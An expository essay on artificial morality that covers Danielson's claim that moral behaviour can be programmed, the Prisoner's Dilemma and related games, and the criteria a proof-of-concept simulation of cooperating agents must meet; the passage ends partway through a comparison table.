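# Programming Moral Behaviour in Simple Games: What a Proof of Concept Shows

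## Background: games, programs and the two claims to be shown

Artificial morality means building computational agents that behave morally, to understand ethics or to make better machines. An agent here is a program that chooses moves in a game. The games are usually small, with two players, two moves each and four possible outcomes. Since the 1980s, philosophers and computer scientists have written such agents, run them against one another and argued about what the scores mean for ethics.

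Peter Danielson, a philosopher at the University of British Columbia who built agents of this kind himself, put the aim of the simplest work into two claims. They appear in *Artificial Morality* (2005), his entry in the *Encyclopedia of Science, Technology, and Ethics*: that "moral behavior can be programmed", and that a computer can model situations of ethical interest. (The online copy of the entry carries no signature, but Danielson's *Curriculum Vitae* (2016) lists it as his, with Macmillan as publisher and 2005 as the date.)

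Both claims are about what is possible, so the natural evidence for them is a proof of concept, a working demonstration that something can be done at least once under stated conditions. The programming claim requires a rule that a computer can follow and that can rightly be called moral. The modelling claim requires a game with the features that make some real situation a moral problem. The terms used for both come from game theory.

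### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In game theory, a game consists of players, the moves open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of moves. Payoffs are numbers that rank outcomes by how much the player prefers them. They need not represent money or selfish aims, so a player who cares only about famine relief also has payoffs. A strategy is a complete rule for choosing moves. In a one-round game it is just a move, but in a game with many rounds it has to cover every course that play might take. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. It need not be good for any of the players. John Nash proved around 1950 that every game with finitely many strategies has at least one equilibrium, provided the players may randomise.

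The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example of a bad one. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the puzzle at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the story about two prisoners to make it accessible to an audience of psychologists. A less familiar story fits the numbers better. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) it comes from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, and it concerns two soldiers at their mortars as an enemy advances on a mountain pass. If both stay, they stop the advance but almost surely suffer injuries. If both flee, the enemy overtakes and captures them. If one flees alone, that soldier escapes unharmed and the other dies holding the pass. Staying is the cooperative move and fleeing is defection:

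| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2 each | 0 for you, 3 for the other |
| **You defect** | 3 for you, 0 for the other | 1 each |

The four payoffs are conventionally labelled T (the temptation, 3), R (the reward for mutual cooperation, 2), P (the punishment for mutual defection, 1) and S (the sucker's payoff, 0). Any numbers with T > R > P > S give the same game.

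If the other soldier stays, you get 2 for staying and 3 for fleeing. If the other soldier flees, you get 0 for staying and 1 for fleeing. Fleeing earns you one point more in either case. The other soldier faces the same payoffs, so you both flee and get 1 each, although you would each have got 2 if you had both stayed.

Mutual defection is also the only equilibrium. From mutual cooperation, either player can move from 2 to 3 by switching. When one player exploits the other, the victim can move from 0 to 1 by switching. At mutual defection, neither player gains by switching alone, since whoever switches drops from 1 to 0. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* makes clear, the argument requires each player to know only their own payoffs. Talking it over does not obviously help either, because a promise to cooperate does not change the payoffs.

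### Why moral philosophers took up the game

Richard Braithwaite, the first professional philosopher to apply game theory formally to an ethical problem, conjectured in a 1954 lecture that it might transform moral philosophy as statistics had transformed the social sciences. It did not, but the Prisoner's Dilemma in particular fitted a puzzle that moral philosophers already had. Everyone expects to be worse off if people consider only their own advantage, yet being moral sometimes means giving up an advantage permanently. The puzzle is how a practice that benefits everyone can include acts that do not benefit the people who perform them.

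In *Morality and Advantage* (1967), David Gauthier examined the thesis that morality is a system of principles that benefits everyone if everyone acts on it, although acting on it requires some people to do what is disadvantageous to them. He used "disadvantageous" strictly, to mean a loss that is never made up, even in the long run.

Gauthier's example is a disarmament pact between two nations in an arms race. Each nation would most like to keep its arms while the other disarms, followed by both disarming, both staying armed, and disarming alone. This is the order of preferences in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If each nation can detect the other's violations, a violation brings a counter-violation and the pact collapses, so a prudent nation keeps its word. If violations stay secret, each nation does better by breaking the pact whatever the other does, so two prudent nations will both break it.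 Both end up worse off, because each loses more from the other's cheating than it gains from its own. Gauthier concluded that everyone does better if all are moral than if all are prudent, but that any single person does better by being prudent.

He set out to show only that the thesis could be true, so the pact is a sort of proof of concept on paper. He thought the thesis was at best an inadequate conception of morality.

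Ullmann-Margalit used the soldiers to suggest a purpose for morality. They need a way to bind themselves to stay at their mortars, as if chained there. On her account, moral norms bind them through a commitment to keep promises and to punish those who break them.

Kuhn (2016), in *Gauthier and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, points to a shift in how Gauthier used the game. In 1967 Gauthier used it to model how morality can have properties that seem to contradict each other. By the time of his book *Morals by Agreement* (1986), it had become a problem for his view that moral behaviour is individually rational. Authorities on game theory have since disputed that the game is an appropriate tool for moral theory. The earlier use looks much safer, because the payoff table is enough to show a conflict between what is good for each player and what is good for all. Showing that a rational player cooperates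 requires either finding a fault in the argument for defection or changing the game.

Repetition is the most common way of changing the game. In a one-shot game the players meet once, with no later round in which to reward or punish a move. In a repeated game the same players meet many times. Take ten rounds against a partner that cooperates until you first defect and then defects for ever. Cooperating throughout earns you 20. Defecting from the start earns 3 and then nine 1s, which is 12. (If you know which round is the last you can defect there and finish with 21, so the trouble has not quite gone away.)

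Repetition can give players a self-interested reason to cooperate, much as detection does for Gauthier's nations. It raises the same doubt, since cooperation that benefits a player in the long run may be only prudence. One-shot cooperation avoids that doubt but faces the argument for defection. Danielson concedes in the *Artificial Morality* entry that in his early work he expected ethics to solve problems that game theorists consider impossible, including one-shot cooperation, and that later writers such as Ken Binmore and Brian Skyrms lowered the expectation. Repeated games have a different difficulty, which is that they have infinitely many equilibria, so proving that a cooperative strategy is one of them does not show why anyone should settle on it.

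### Treating an agent as a program

In the early 1980s, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments in which he asked experts to submit programs to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Danielson notes that Axelrod was assuming a computer program can specify everything relevant to such a player.

Each agent is a program that takes an input, applies a rule and returns an output. The shortest agents ignore the input. An unconditional cooperator always returns "cooperate", and an unconditional defector always returns "defect". More interesting agents base their output on information such as the history of play or the principle that the other agent follows. The program is the whole player, with no separate character or motive behind the code.

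That leaves out much of what people ordinarily mean by morality, but it forces the theorist to be specific. Anyone who wants to code "be fair" has to decide what the agent observes, what its first move is, and how it responds to a betrayal and for how long. A critic can then read each of those decisions and reject it, and another researcher can run the same code against different opponents.

Axelrod's abstract game let him use simple agents and avoid modelling full human moral decision-making. A program with anything like human judgement would have to recognise persons, harms, promises and excuses, and if it behaved well, it would be hard to tell which part was responsible. Simple agents can also be tested exhaustively. If an agent can react only to the other player's last move, it needs an opening move and a reply to each of two possible moves, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible programs.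 Danielson describes the same procedure on a larger scale, with every possible machine up to a given complexity, and credits it to Binmore. Theorists can then try out a variety of agents instead of having to find the perfect one by argument, which has some appeal in a subject long divided into rival schools.

The problem is not easy even when the agents are simple. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program played a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The Prisoner's Dilemma mixes common and conflicting interests, so the rule that does best in one population of players may do badly in another.

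A standing objection to all simulation is that programs make the modeller's assumptions hard to find and criticise. Danielson accepts that this applies here. Short programs partly address the problem, because a reader can check ten lines of code. But the choice of 3 as the payoff for exploiting a cooperator is also an assumption, and it is outside the agent's code.

### From McCulloch's robots to Danielson's

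The idea of studying ethics through game-playing machines is older than the tournaments. In September 1952 Warren McCulloch, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), presented a paper on it at a conference on science, philosophy and religion in New York. The paper was published as *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots* (1956).

McCulloch described a machine with two feedback circuits, one that drives it to play and another that drives it to win. Without being given the rules, the circuit should work out both the rules and the winning moves of a game like chess, because its opponents quit when it makes illegal or losing moves. It begins almost at random. Failure disrupts the machine's internal state, but success does not, and a memory records which actions led to which results. McCulloch cited an estimate of about 10¹³ bits for that memory, a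 little over a terabyte.

McCulloch used the word "ethics" for behaviour that develops in social intercourse and serves the ends which the association creates. His model of society was the smallest possible, two associates, and he warned against reading it as an analysis of anything larger. A chess machine cannot have a game alone, so the value of playing exists only because two machines have joined together. He called this value social in the sense that the players share it. This sense of "social" is thin, because the machines share an interest in having a game but each tries to beat the other within it, and chess has no counterpart to the outcome in which both soldiers stay.

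The paper's distinction between three kinds of machine has held up better. McCulloch's "ethical" machine learns the rules by playing, his "moral" machine has them in its program from the start, and his "virtuous" machine is wired so that it cannot break them. The ethical machine can also learn Go, checkers or any other game its society plays, but it never knows the rules for certain. If it has concluded in chess that nobody may move two pieces at once, it cannot explain castling when an opponent first does it. If an opponent cheats consistently, it will take the cheating to be one of the rules. In these terms, an agent programmed with the principle of cooperation is a moral machine. An agent that learns how to behave from its partners is an ethical machine, and can likewise learn bad behaviour from them.

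McCulloch specified a circuit but did not report building one, so his paper is a sketch rather than a proof of concept. It also lacked a game that poses a moral problem. Gauthier and others found that game in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Axelrod got people to write programs to play it, and Danielson combined the moral question with the programming. Danielson had worked in Tokyo in 1984–85 as a software consultant to Sony. He lists a 1986 paper on the moral significance of Tit for Tat, the strategy that won Axelrod's tournaments, and a 1991 paper on the Prisoner's Dilemma in the programming language Prolog. In his 1992 book, *Artificial Morality: Virtuous Robots for Virtual Games*, he built moral robots that do better than amoral competitors in a tournament of games, and he sided with Gauthier in arguing that rational choice can include moral constraint.

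### Moral engineering and moral science

By 2005 Danielson was dividing this kind of work into engineering and science, a distinction he took from artificial intelligence. The goal of moral engineering is a program that works, while moral science also requires realism, meaning that the program works in something like the way people do. He cites Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, which is a feat of engineering but not a model of how humans think about chess. An effective ethical program might likewise reveal nothing about human ethics.

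For Danielson, the clearest cases of moral science are models that researchers test on human subjects. He cites the sociologist Peter Kollock, who proposed that people manage to cooperate because they perceive a social dilemma as a more benign game, an assurance game. Swapping the 3 and the 2 in the table above produces an assurance game. Exploiting a cooperator then gives a player less than cooperating with them, so each player wants to cooperate as long as the other does. Kollock ran experiments on people to find out whether they really see dilemmas this way, a question that no tournament among programs could have answered.

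Both of Danielson's claims are engineering claims. The fact that human beings do not decide by ten-line rules is therefore no objection to the programming claim, and a winning program is no evidence about how human beings decide. The modelling claim, however, requires the game to resemble the situation it models, even though the agent need not resemble a person. If the game's payoffs leave out whatever makes overfishing or a broken promise wrong, an agent can play it flawlessly without having faced an ethically interesting situation.

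## What a demonstration has to show before it counts

A proof of concept in this field has to include more than a program that runs. One line of code that returns "cooperate" whatever the input is enough to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If Danielson's claim that moral behaviour can be programmed required only that, nobody would need to demonstrate it. It helps to know what else is required before writing any agents.

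### What a proof of concept is for

Elliott (2021) complains in *Proof of Concept Research* that researchers often pursue proof of concept research although the criteria for evaluating it remain vague. His framework includes prototypes, proof of concept demonstrations and post facto (after the fact) demonstrations, and he illustrates it with a case from theoretical evolutionary genetics. The case is helpful here because theoretical geneticists work with models, as the builders of game-playing agents do.

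Software engineers also use the term, and they too separate a proof of concept from a prototype. *Proof of Concept as a First-Class Architectural Decision Instrument* (2026) describes it as a short-lived experiment whose main output is evidence, with the code as a by-product. The people running it should plan it, carry it out and then use the result to make a decision. In two industrial case studies, working through those phases revealed hidden requirements and tied the measurements to success criteria, which the original trials had left implicit or omitted. The paper also names a common failure, the "Undocumented Architectural Experiment", in which a trial influences a major decision but leaves no lasting record of what was learned. The equivalent in artificial morality would be a table of tournament scores published without the entrants' code, so that readers could see which agent won but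 couldn't find out why.

Evolutionary biologists have thought hardest about what a proof of concept is evidence of. Servedio, Brandvain and colleagues (2014), in *Not Just a Theory*, argue that a proof-of-concept model tests the logic of a verbal argument. When someone claims that certain conditions lead to a certain outcome, the modeller writes the conditions as mathematics, works out what follows, and compares the result with the claimed outcome. If they differ, the verbal argument is wrong as it stands, and no fieldwork is needed to show it.

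The biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed that indiscriminate altruism, helping others to one's own detriment whether or not they help back, can evolve if individuals interact mostly with kin, and that kin will meet more often if animals stay near their birthplace. Biologists long assumed that staying put was therefore enough for altruism to evolve, until a simple model by Taylor showed that it is not. Animals that stay near their kin also compete with them, and in the model the harm from that competition exactly cancels the benefit of the help. The verbal argument had seemed sound because it left this competition out. Altruism needs some further condition to evolve, for instance about when animals disperse relative to when they breed.

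An argument about cooperating agents can go wrong in the same way. Take the claim that agents who hold to a cooperative principle do better than agents who don't, as long as they can recognise one another. Servedio and colleagues sort a model's assumptions into three groups, and the sorting works well here:

- Critical assumptions belong to the claim itself. The payoffs have to form a Prisoner's Dilemma and the agents have to be able to recognise one another. Change either and the program tests some other claim.
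- Exploratory assumptions are ones the modeller should vary to see what happens, such as how often recognition fails or how many defectors there are at the start.
- Logistical assumptions keep the model manageable. Every agent might meet every other equally often, say, or computing a move might cost nothing. They are acceptable if they do not change the character of the result, and the modeller has to be open about whether they do.

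Servedio and colleagues argue that a model has no biological meaning if its critical assumptions have no support from data or observation. The steps from assumptions to results need no such support, because the mathematics guarantees them. Simulations offer a weaker guarantee, because a run covers only the payoff values someone entered, while a proof can cover all of them. One successful run is enough to refute the claim that an outcome can never happen, but it is poor evidence that the outcome usually happens.

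### Arnold's three conditions

Eckhart Arnold, a philosopher who has written a book of such simulations himself, is much more critical of the large literature that followed Axelrod's tournaments. Arnold (2013), in *Simulation Models of the Evolution of Cooperation as Proofs of Logical Possibilities*, holds that a simulation of this kind proves only that its results follow from its assumptions. The results are then logically possible, meaning that someone can describe the mechanism without contradicting themselves, but they may still be impossible in the world. The mechanism may violate a law of nature, or the conditions it needs may not exist anywhere. Even where the mechanism could operate, the cooperation that people observe may have different causes.

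Arnold treats "proof of concept" as another name for a proof of logical possibility. On his reading, Axelrod proved the concept of reciprocal altruism (helping those who help in return) but nothing about any particular animal or person. He thinks a purely theoretical simulation is still worth having if it reveals something surprising, completes a best explanation, or proves a possibility that is also a real one researchers can identify in the world.

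Arnold's example of a surprising result comes from the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. In the early 1960s, Lorenz found that tiny differences in the starting values of equations with no element of chance could lead to completely different outcomes. Hardly anyone had noticed this before, so showing that it could happen at all was a discovery. Arnold thinks Axelrod's result was not surprising in this way. Game theorists had known since the 1950s that players can sustain cooperation in a repeated game by punishing anyone who departs from it (the folk theorem), and the biologist Robert Trivers had described reciprocal altruism in 1971. Axelrod's model illustrates both ideas well, but Arnold doesn't think this justifies the many variants that followed.

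Gregor Mendel's peas illustrate inference to the best explanation. Mendel crossed round-pea plants with wrinkled-pea plants. All the offspring had round peas, but wrinkled peas reappeared in the next generation, outnumbered three to one. This ratio follows if every plant carries two copies of a hereditary factor and passes on one at random, and peas are wrinkled only when both copies are of the wrinkled type. The first generation of offspring then has one copy of each type, and crossing two of those plants gives four equally likely combinations, three of which contain a round copy. The same reasoning applied to two independent traits gives a ratio of 9:3:3:1, which Mendel also found.

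Nobody in Mendel's time could observe the factors. Arnold thinks we accept the explanation anyway because it is hard to imagine another mechanism that is as simple and produces the same numbers. When there is only one serious candidate, we only have to show that it can produce the result.

Behaviour that looks cooperative can usually be explained in more than one way. In 1987 the biologist Manfred Milinski studied sticklebacks, small fish that sometimes leave their shoal to inspect a predator, using a mirror to give a fish an apparent companion. When the companion seemed to hang back, the real fish stopped advancing too, as expected if it was playing Tit for Tat and copying its partner's last move. However, a fish might also keep pace with another because approaching a predator alone is more dangerous. After ten years of argument, Milinski and a colleague, Parker, concluded that they could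 not tell from the data whether the behaviour was cooperative at all.

Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregated neighbourhoods is Arnold's example of a real possibility. Red and green agents live on a checkerboard with a few empty squares. An agent with too few neighbours of its own colour moves to the nearest empty square where it would be content. If the minimum share is 30 per cent, every agent can be content in a mixed neighbourhood, even as part of a local minority, but the board still separates into red and green districts. This is surprising in its own right, since it means nobody can infer from a segregated city that its residents wanted segregation.

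Arnold has two reasons for thinking that what happens on the board could also happen in a city. Researchers can measure the crucial input by asking people in surveys what share of their neighbours would have to belong to their own group. The model's unrealistic features also seem not to matter much, since the districts still form when modellers replace the checkerboard with a different layout. Even so, the actual cause in any given city may be something else, such as house prices combined with unequal incomes, or plain racism.

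Axelrod's model does badly by comparison. Its inputs are payoffs, which in biology stand for reproductive success, and nobody knows how to measure how much being groomed adds to an ape's reproductive success. This matters because Arnold found that small changes in the payoffs often change the results.

Arnold disagrees with Servedio and colleagues less than their tones suggest. Both want evidence from outside the model before anyone draws conclusions about nature, but they disagree about whether correcting a piece of reasoning is worthwhile by itself. Arnold does not believe in theoretical understanding that never leads to empirical explanation, and he calls social simulations without an empirical object "more or less trivial programming exercises". Taylor's model looks like a good answer to that view, because it corrected an inference that biologists were making and showed them which further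 facts to look for.

### Does the objection apply to a program?

"Programming exercise" is an odd criticism of the claim that moral behaviour can be programmed. A simulated stickleback is not a fish, so someone has to show that fish behave like it. But an agent in artificial morality is itself a program, so running it produces an actual instance. This shows that programmed moral behaviour is not only logically possible but also really possible under natural laws.

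The other half of the criticism is the word "trivial". Arnold's condition about surprise applies rather well to engineering too. The folk theorem had already established that cooperation is possible in a repeated game, so a program that cooperates there is not very surprising. A program that cooperated in a one-shot game without losing points to defectors would be a discovery, as Lorenz's calculations were, or at least the game theorists who think it impossible would have to say which of their assumptions it had broken.

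The objection applies fully again when someone uses the program to draw conclusions about people. The social theorist Rudolf Schüßler built a simulation in which self-interested agents can leave a partner at any time, and stable cooperation still develops. He used it to argue against a thesis he attributed to the sociologists Émile Durkheim and Talcott Parsons, that a society of rational egoists cannot sustain cooperation. Arnold replies that a sociologist can accept the result for artificial agents and still deny it for human beings, whose psychology was the subject of the thesis.

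Axelrod's most famous application has a similar weakness. On parts of the Western Front in the First World War, soldiers on both sides avoided shooting to kill in the hope that the enemy would do the same, and Axelrod explained this as cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. But the historian Tony Ashworth, whose research Axelrod relied on, found that such truces prevailed in only about a third of cases, and that the most important factor was whether the troops were elite units. One can fit this into the model by giving elite soldiers payoffs that put valour above survival, but this only adds to the model what Ashworth had already found. Arnold objects that we could have guessed without any model that elite soldiers would follow their orders.

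Danielson's modelling claim needs evidence from outside the program, but it may not need much. Only the order of the four payoffs matters in a one-shot game, so anyone who treats Gauthier's disarmament pact as a Prisoner's Dilemma has to show how each nation ranks the outcomes, but not how strongly it prefers one to another. Claims about evolution need more evidence, because how fast a strategy spreads, and often whether it spreads at all, depends on the sizes of the payoffs.

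Even when a demonstration is only about programs, its builders usually want the result to apply more widely. Malaterre and Nghe (2026), in *The logic of proof-of-concept research*, call the likelihood that it will do so projectability. Their formal model has three properties. The first defines the objects under study, the second is what the researchers set out to demonstrate, and the third is promised in the background. For a cooperating agent, the first might be that it is a program playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, the second that it cooperates with cooperators while protecting itself from defectors, and the third that programs like it would behave decently in situations people care about. Inferring the promise from the demonstration is not deductively valid. The strength of the inference depends on how likely the properties are to occur together, and a score in a game with two moves does not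 provide that probability.

### What makes the behaviour moral

Even if the program runs and scores well, something still has to justify calling it "moral". In his 1992 book, Danielson proposes a test of performance, in which moral agents should be able to solve social problems that amoral agents cannot. The obvious way to test this is to put both kinds of agent into a world with such a problem, like mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and see which do better.

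Performance cannot be the only test, because changing the game can improve it without changing the agents. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes proposed a sovereign who punishes cheating. If a sovereign takes two points from every defector, defecting on a cooperator scores 1 instead of 3, and defecting on a defector scores −1 instead of 1. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does, so two amoral agents will cooperate and score 2 each.

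Danielson therefore identifies morality with "impartial self-constraint". An agent constrains itself when it passes up a gain. If its partner in a one-shot game is certain to cooperate, a constrained agent could get 3 by defecting, but it cooperates and gets 2. Impartiality is harder to find in a program. A reasonable minimum is that the rule should not favour whoever is running it, so that its author could accept everyone else using it too.

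If constraint pays, it may seem strange to call it constraint. The answer is to look separately at the move and at the principle behind it. In a one-shot game, each act of cooperating with a certain cooperator is disadvantageous in Gauthier's strict sense, but having the principle can still be profitable if other agents cooperate only with those who have it. (By this standard Tit for Tat may be merely prudent.)

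Danielson starts from self-interested agents because they are the hardest case, and he does not claim that people are like that. He wants to show, without relying on moral premises, that constraint is useful even to an agent that cares only about its own payoff. He does not try to justify rationality itself, because an argument has to start somewhere.

An early critic of Danielson's book replied that its agents are too empty to be moral. Danielson describes them as generators of actions, and they have no character apart from following rules and seeking benefit. If they differ from people in important ways, Danielson has to explain why their scores bear on what people owe one another, and if they don't, he has a very poor idea of people. The critic also objected to putting all benefit on a single scale, which implies that the pleasure of working with someone and the pride of managing alone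 differ only in amount. Another objection was that people become moral agents through their relations with particular others, whereas these programs are fully formed before the tournament starts.

The programming claim survives this, because behaviour can meet a moral standard whatever produces it. His larger ambition of justifying morality to human beings is much more vulnerable, because that argument depends on the agents resembling people. The complaint about a single scale also counts against some models, because no choice of T, R, P and S can represent a real dispute in which the things at stake cannot be ranked against each other.

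In a 2006 article, *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics*, the philosopher James Moor distinguished implicit from explicit ethical agents. The distinction helps to describe more exactly what a program has achieved. An implicit ethical agent behaves acceptably because its designers built it to. A cash machine that pays out the correct amount is an example, though it has no representation of honesty. An explicit ethical agent represents ethical considerations and uses them to work out what to do. Moor reserved a further category, full ethical agents, for beings such as adult humans, who have consciousness, intentions and free will.

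Most agents in this literature are implicit ethical agents. Even a program that examines its partner's principle before moving usually represents only what the partner will do, and the programmer has made the judgement that it is right to cooperate with such a partner. That is enough for moral behaviour in Danielson's sense, but because the moral judgement is outside the code, whoever presents the demonstration has to state and defend it.

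### A checklist, and a program that fails it

A demonstration that moral behaviour can be programmed should come with five things:

1. **A stated problem.** The builder gives the moves, the payoffs, the number of rounds and what each agent can observe, and explains why the situation is a moral problem.
2. **An amoral comparison.** At least one agent that simply pursues its own payoff plays under the same conditions.
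3. **A program that runs.** Other people can read the code and run it themselves.
4. **A measure of success.** The builder chooses it before seeing the scores.
5. **A separate moral verdict.** The builder gives a reason for calling the behaviour moral that does not consist in its having won.

The unconditional cooperator from the start of this section satisfies the third item, but that alone means almost nothing. The program returns the same word every time, and the word has a meaning only because of the payoff table. If the labels on the two moves were swapped, the same line of code would be an unconditional defector.

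A demonstration could use the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma as its problem and unconditional defectors as the comparison. Let *c* be the share of cooperators in a large population where agents meet at random. A cooperator gets 2 from other cooperators and 0 from defectors, for an average of 2*c*. A defector gets 3 from cooperators and 1 from other defectors, for an average of 3*c* + (1 − *c*) = 1 + 2*c*. Defectors therefore average one point more than cooperators, whatever the mixture. With equal numbers of each, for example, cooperators average 1 and defectors average 2.

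The same agent succeeds under a different measure, which compares the average score of a population of cooperators with that of a separate population of defectors. The cooperators get 2 each and the defectors get 1, so the one-line program has solved a social problem that amoral agents could not. A builder who picked the measure after seeing both sets of scores could report either success or failure, which is why the fourth item requires choosing the measure first.

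Judging the program morally is no easier. It gives up a point at every move, so it seems self-constrained, and some people would call it saintly. But it also gives 3 points to every exploiter it meets, and would keep doing so even if they were using those points to drive out everyone else. The code would be the same whether its designer had a principle in mind, such as turning the other cheek, or just wanted the shortest possible program.

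To improve on it, an agent must keep the 2 points it gets with its own kind and avoid the 0 it gets against defectors. It must therefore be able to tell the two apart, and the information it can use to do so depends on the game.

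## Choosing a game that poses a moral problem

Danielson's second claim, that a computer can model ethically interesting situations, depends more on the payoffs than on the agents. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the usual game, but swapping two of its payoffs produces a different moral problem, and some problems need a different kind of payoff table. One sensible approach is to take one aspect of moral life at a time, as the philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander did in a 2007 book. According to Gintis's review, *The Structural Evolution of Morality*, the book has separate chapters of modelling on fairness, trust, cooperation and retaliation.

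The Prisoner's Dilemma is a good model of promise-keeping. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart, so that each could use the other's help. The farmer whose corn ripens later expects nothing in return for helping today, so he doesn't help, and both lose their harvests. In *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, the legal philosopher Lothar Philipps (1994) finds the same structure in any contract that no court will enforce. His modern example is plea bargaining in Germany, which was officially not allowed at the time but happened constantly. The defendant could not make the judge keep to the deal, and the judge could not be sure the confession was true.

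### Chicken and the dike

In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Swerving is the cooperative move:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2 each | 1 for you, 3 for the other |
| **You defect** | 3 for you, 1 for the other | 0 each |

The ranking differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma only in that mutual defection is now the worst outcome, so the order is T > R > S > P. You do best to drive on if the other driver swerves, and to swerve if the other driver drives on. There are two equilibria in which one player yields and the other gets a payoff of 3, and a third in which both players toss a coin to decide.

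Philipps takes a less reckless example from Taylor and Ward (1982). Two Dutch farmers have fields behind the same dike, and a storm tide is coming. Each wants the dike repaired but would rather the other did the work. If both work on it, the dike holds and neither loses much time. If only one works, it still holds, but that farmer loses a lot of time while the neighbour does something profitable. If neither works, the sea floods both farms.

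This raises questions about threats and about who should carry a shared burden. A farmer who can convincingly refuse to work will get the neighbour to do all of it. Philipps points out that the same payoff table describes both cutthroat competition, where people defect by doing something, and the upkeep of a common good, where they defect by doing nothing. Many people think that difference matters morally, even though the payoffs are the same.

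### The Stag Hunt

The assurance game is better known as the Stag Hunt, after a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can go off and catch a hare alone:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 each | 0 for you, 2 for the other |
| **You defect** | 2 for you, 0 for the other | 1 each |

In the stag hunt, R > T > P > S, and mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. The game isolates trust because neither hunter gains by exploiting the other, so the only reason to defect is doubt about what the other will do.

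How much trust you need to hunt the stag depends on the payoffs. Let *p* be the probability that your partner hunts the stag. Hunting the stag earns you 3*p* on average and hunting a hare earns 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so you should hunt the stag if *p* is more than a half. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a stag is worth 4 to each hunter and a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, so *p* must be more than three-quarters. Cooperation is much harder to rely on in larger groups. If ten people must all keep a secret and each has an even chance of leaking it, the chance that the other nine all stay silent is 1 in 512.

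Critics such as Robert Sugden and Ken Binmore have argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma is the wrong model of cooperation because its cooperative outcome is not an equilibrium, so the problem can't be solved. The Stag Hunt represents cooperation as difficult but possible. *Assuring Cooperation* (2010) argues that the usual ways out of a Prisoner's Dilemma in practice leave the players in an assurance game, where coordinating is still hard. This is a good reason to study the Stag Hunt, but the two games aren't interchangeable, because a player who needs only reassurance has a different problem from one who would cheat a partner known to be honest.

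Making both swaps at once removes the moral problem. The order is then R > T > S > P, and cooperating is better whatever the other player does. Heckathorn (1996) calls this the privileged game. A group reaches it when a collective good becomes so valuable that anyone who stopped contributing would lose more than they saved. Hobbes's sovereign, who takes two points from every defector, has the same effect on the Prisoner's Dilemma. Bruns (2018), in *From Tragedy to Win-win*, treats such swaps as a way of designing institutions that move people from the Prisoner's Dilemma to the Stag Hunt and then to a game in which their interests coincide. That is good policy, but a builder who sets up the privileged game by accident will find that every agent cooperates, including the selfish ones.

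### Dividing and contributing

None of these games can represent a quarrel over shares. The simplest division game has two players and a cake of six slices. Each demands a number of slices without knowing what the other will demand. If there is enough cake for both demands, each player gets what they asked for, and otherwise nobody gets anything. With demands limited to 2, 3 or 4, the payoffs are as follows, yours first:

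| | Other demands 2 | Other demands 3 | Other demands 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **You demand 2** | 2, 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **You demand 3** | 3, 2 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **You demand 4** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Three pairs of demands use up the cake exactly (2 and 4, 3 and 3, 4 and 2), and all three are equilibria. If the other player is going to demand 4, your best demand is 2. Self-interest therefore gives no reason to prefer the equal split, which makes this a game about fairness. Brian Skyrms and others have used simulated evolution to find out when populations settle on the equal split.

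Free riding usually needs more than two players. In a public goods game, everyone decides whether to pay into a common fund, which grows by some factor and is then split equally. Suppose that four people have 10 points each and the fund doubles. Each contribution of 10 becomes 20, of which the contributor gets back 5:

| Number of others who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **You contribute** | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
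| **You keep your 10** | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |

Keeping your money always leaves you 5 better off. If everyone keeps theirs, they each finish with 10, when they could have had 20.

The philosopher Philip Pettit distinguished free riding from foul dealing, which can be hard to tell apart in this sort of game. A free rider enjoys a benefit that others have provided. A foul dealer gains by hurting others, like the one applicant who lies on a form when all the candidates for a job are equally qualified. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version of the distinction, a free rider's defection does not by itself hurt the people who cooperate. In the public goods game above, however, each withheld contribution leaves every other member 5 points worse off, so withholding looks more like foul dealing, even though the game is known as an example of free riding.

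A game with a threshold gives a purer case of free riding. Suppose 25 people support a proposal that needs 13 votes to pass. Once 13 have voted, the other 12 can stay at home without harming anyone. Voting is worth the trouble only to someone whose vote would be the thirteenth. Defection therefore no longer beats cooperation in every case, and there is an equilibrium in which exactly 13 people vote.

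The new moral question is who gets to be among the 12, and it differs from one commons to another. When the good is protection from a disease and the vaccine carries some risk, people tend to think that everyone should get vaccinated. When the good is a pasture that can feed a limited number of cows, banning all grazing would be silly, and the farmers need a fair way to choose whose cows graze.

### One rule in three games

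The rule "do what the other does" shows how much the moral description of a program depends on the choice of game. The rule works in a single round if the other player moves first and the agent sees the move. The comparison is a self-interested agent that picks the reply with the higher payoff.

| Game | Other's move | Copying earns | Self-interest earns | Cost of copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | Cooperate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
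| | Defect | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Chicken** | Cooperate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| | Defect | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Stag Hunt** | Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| | Defect | 1 | 1 | 0 |

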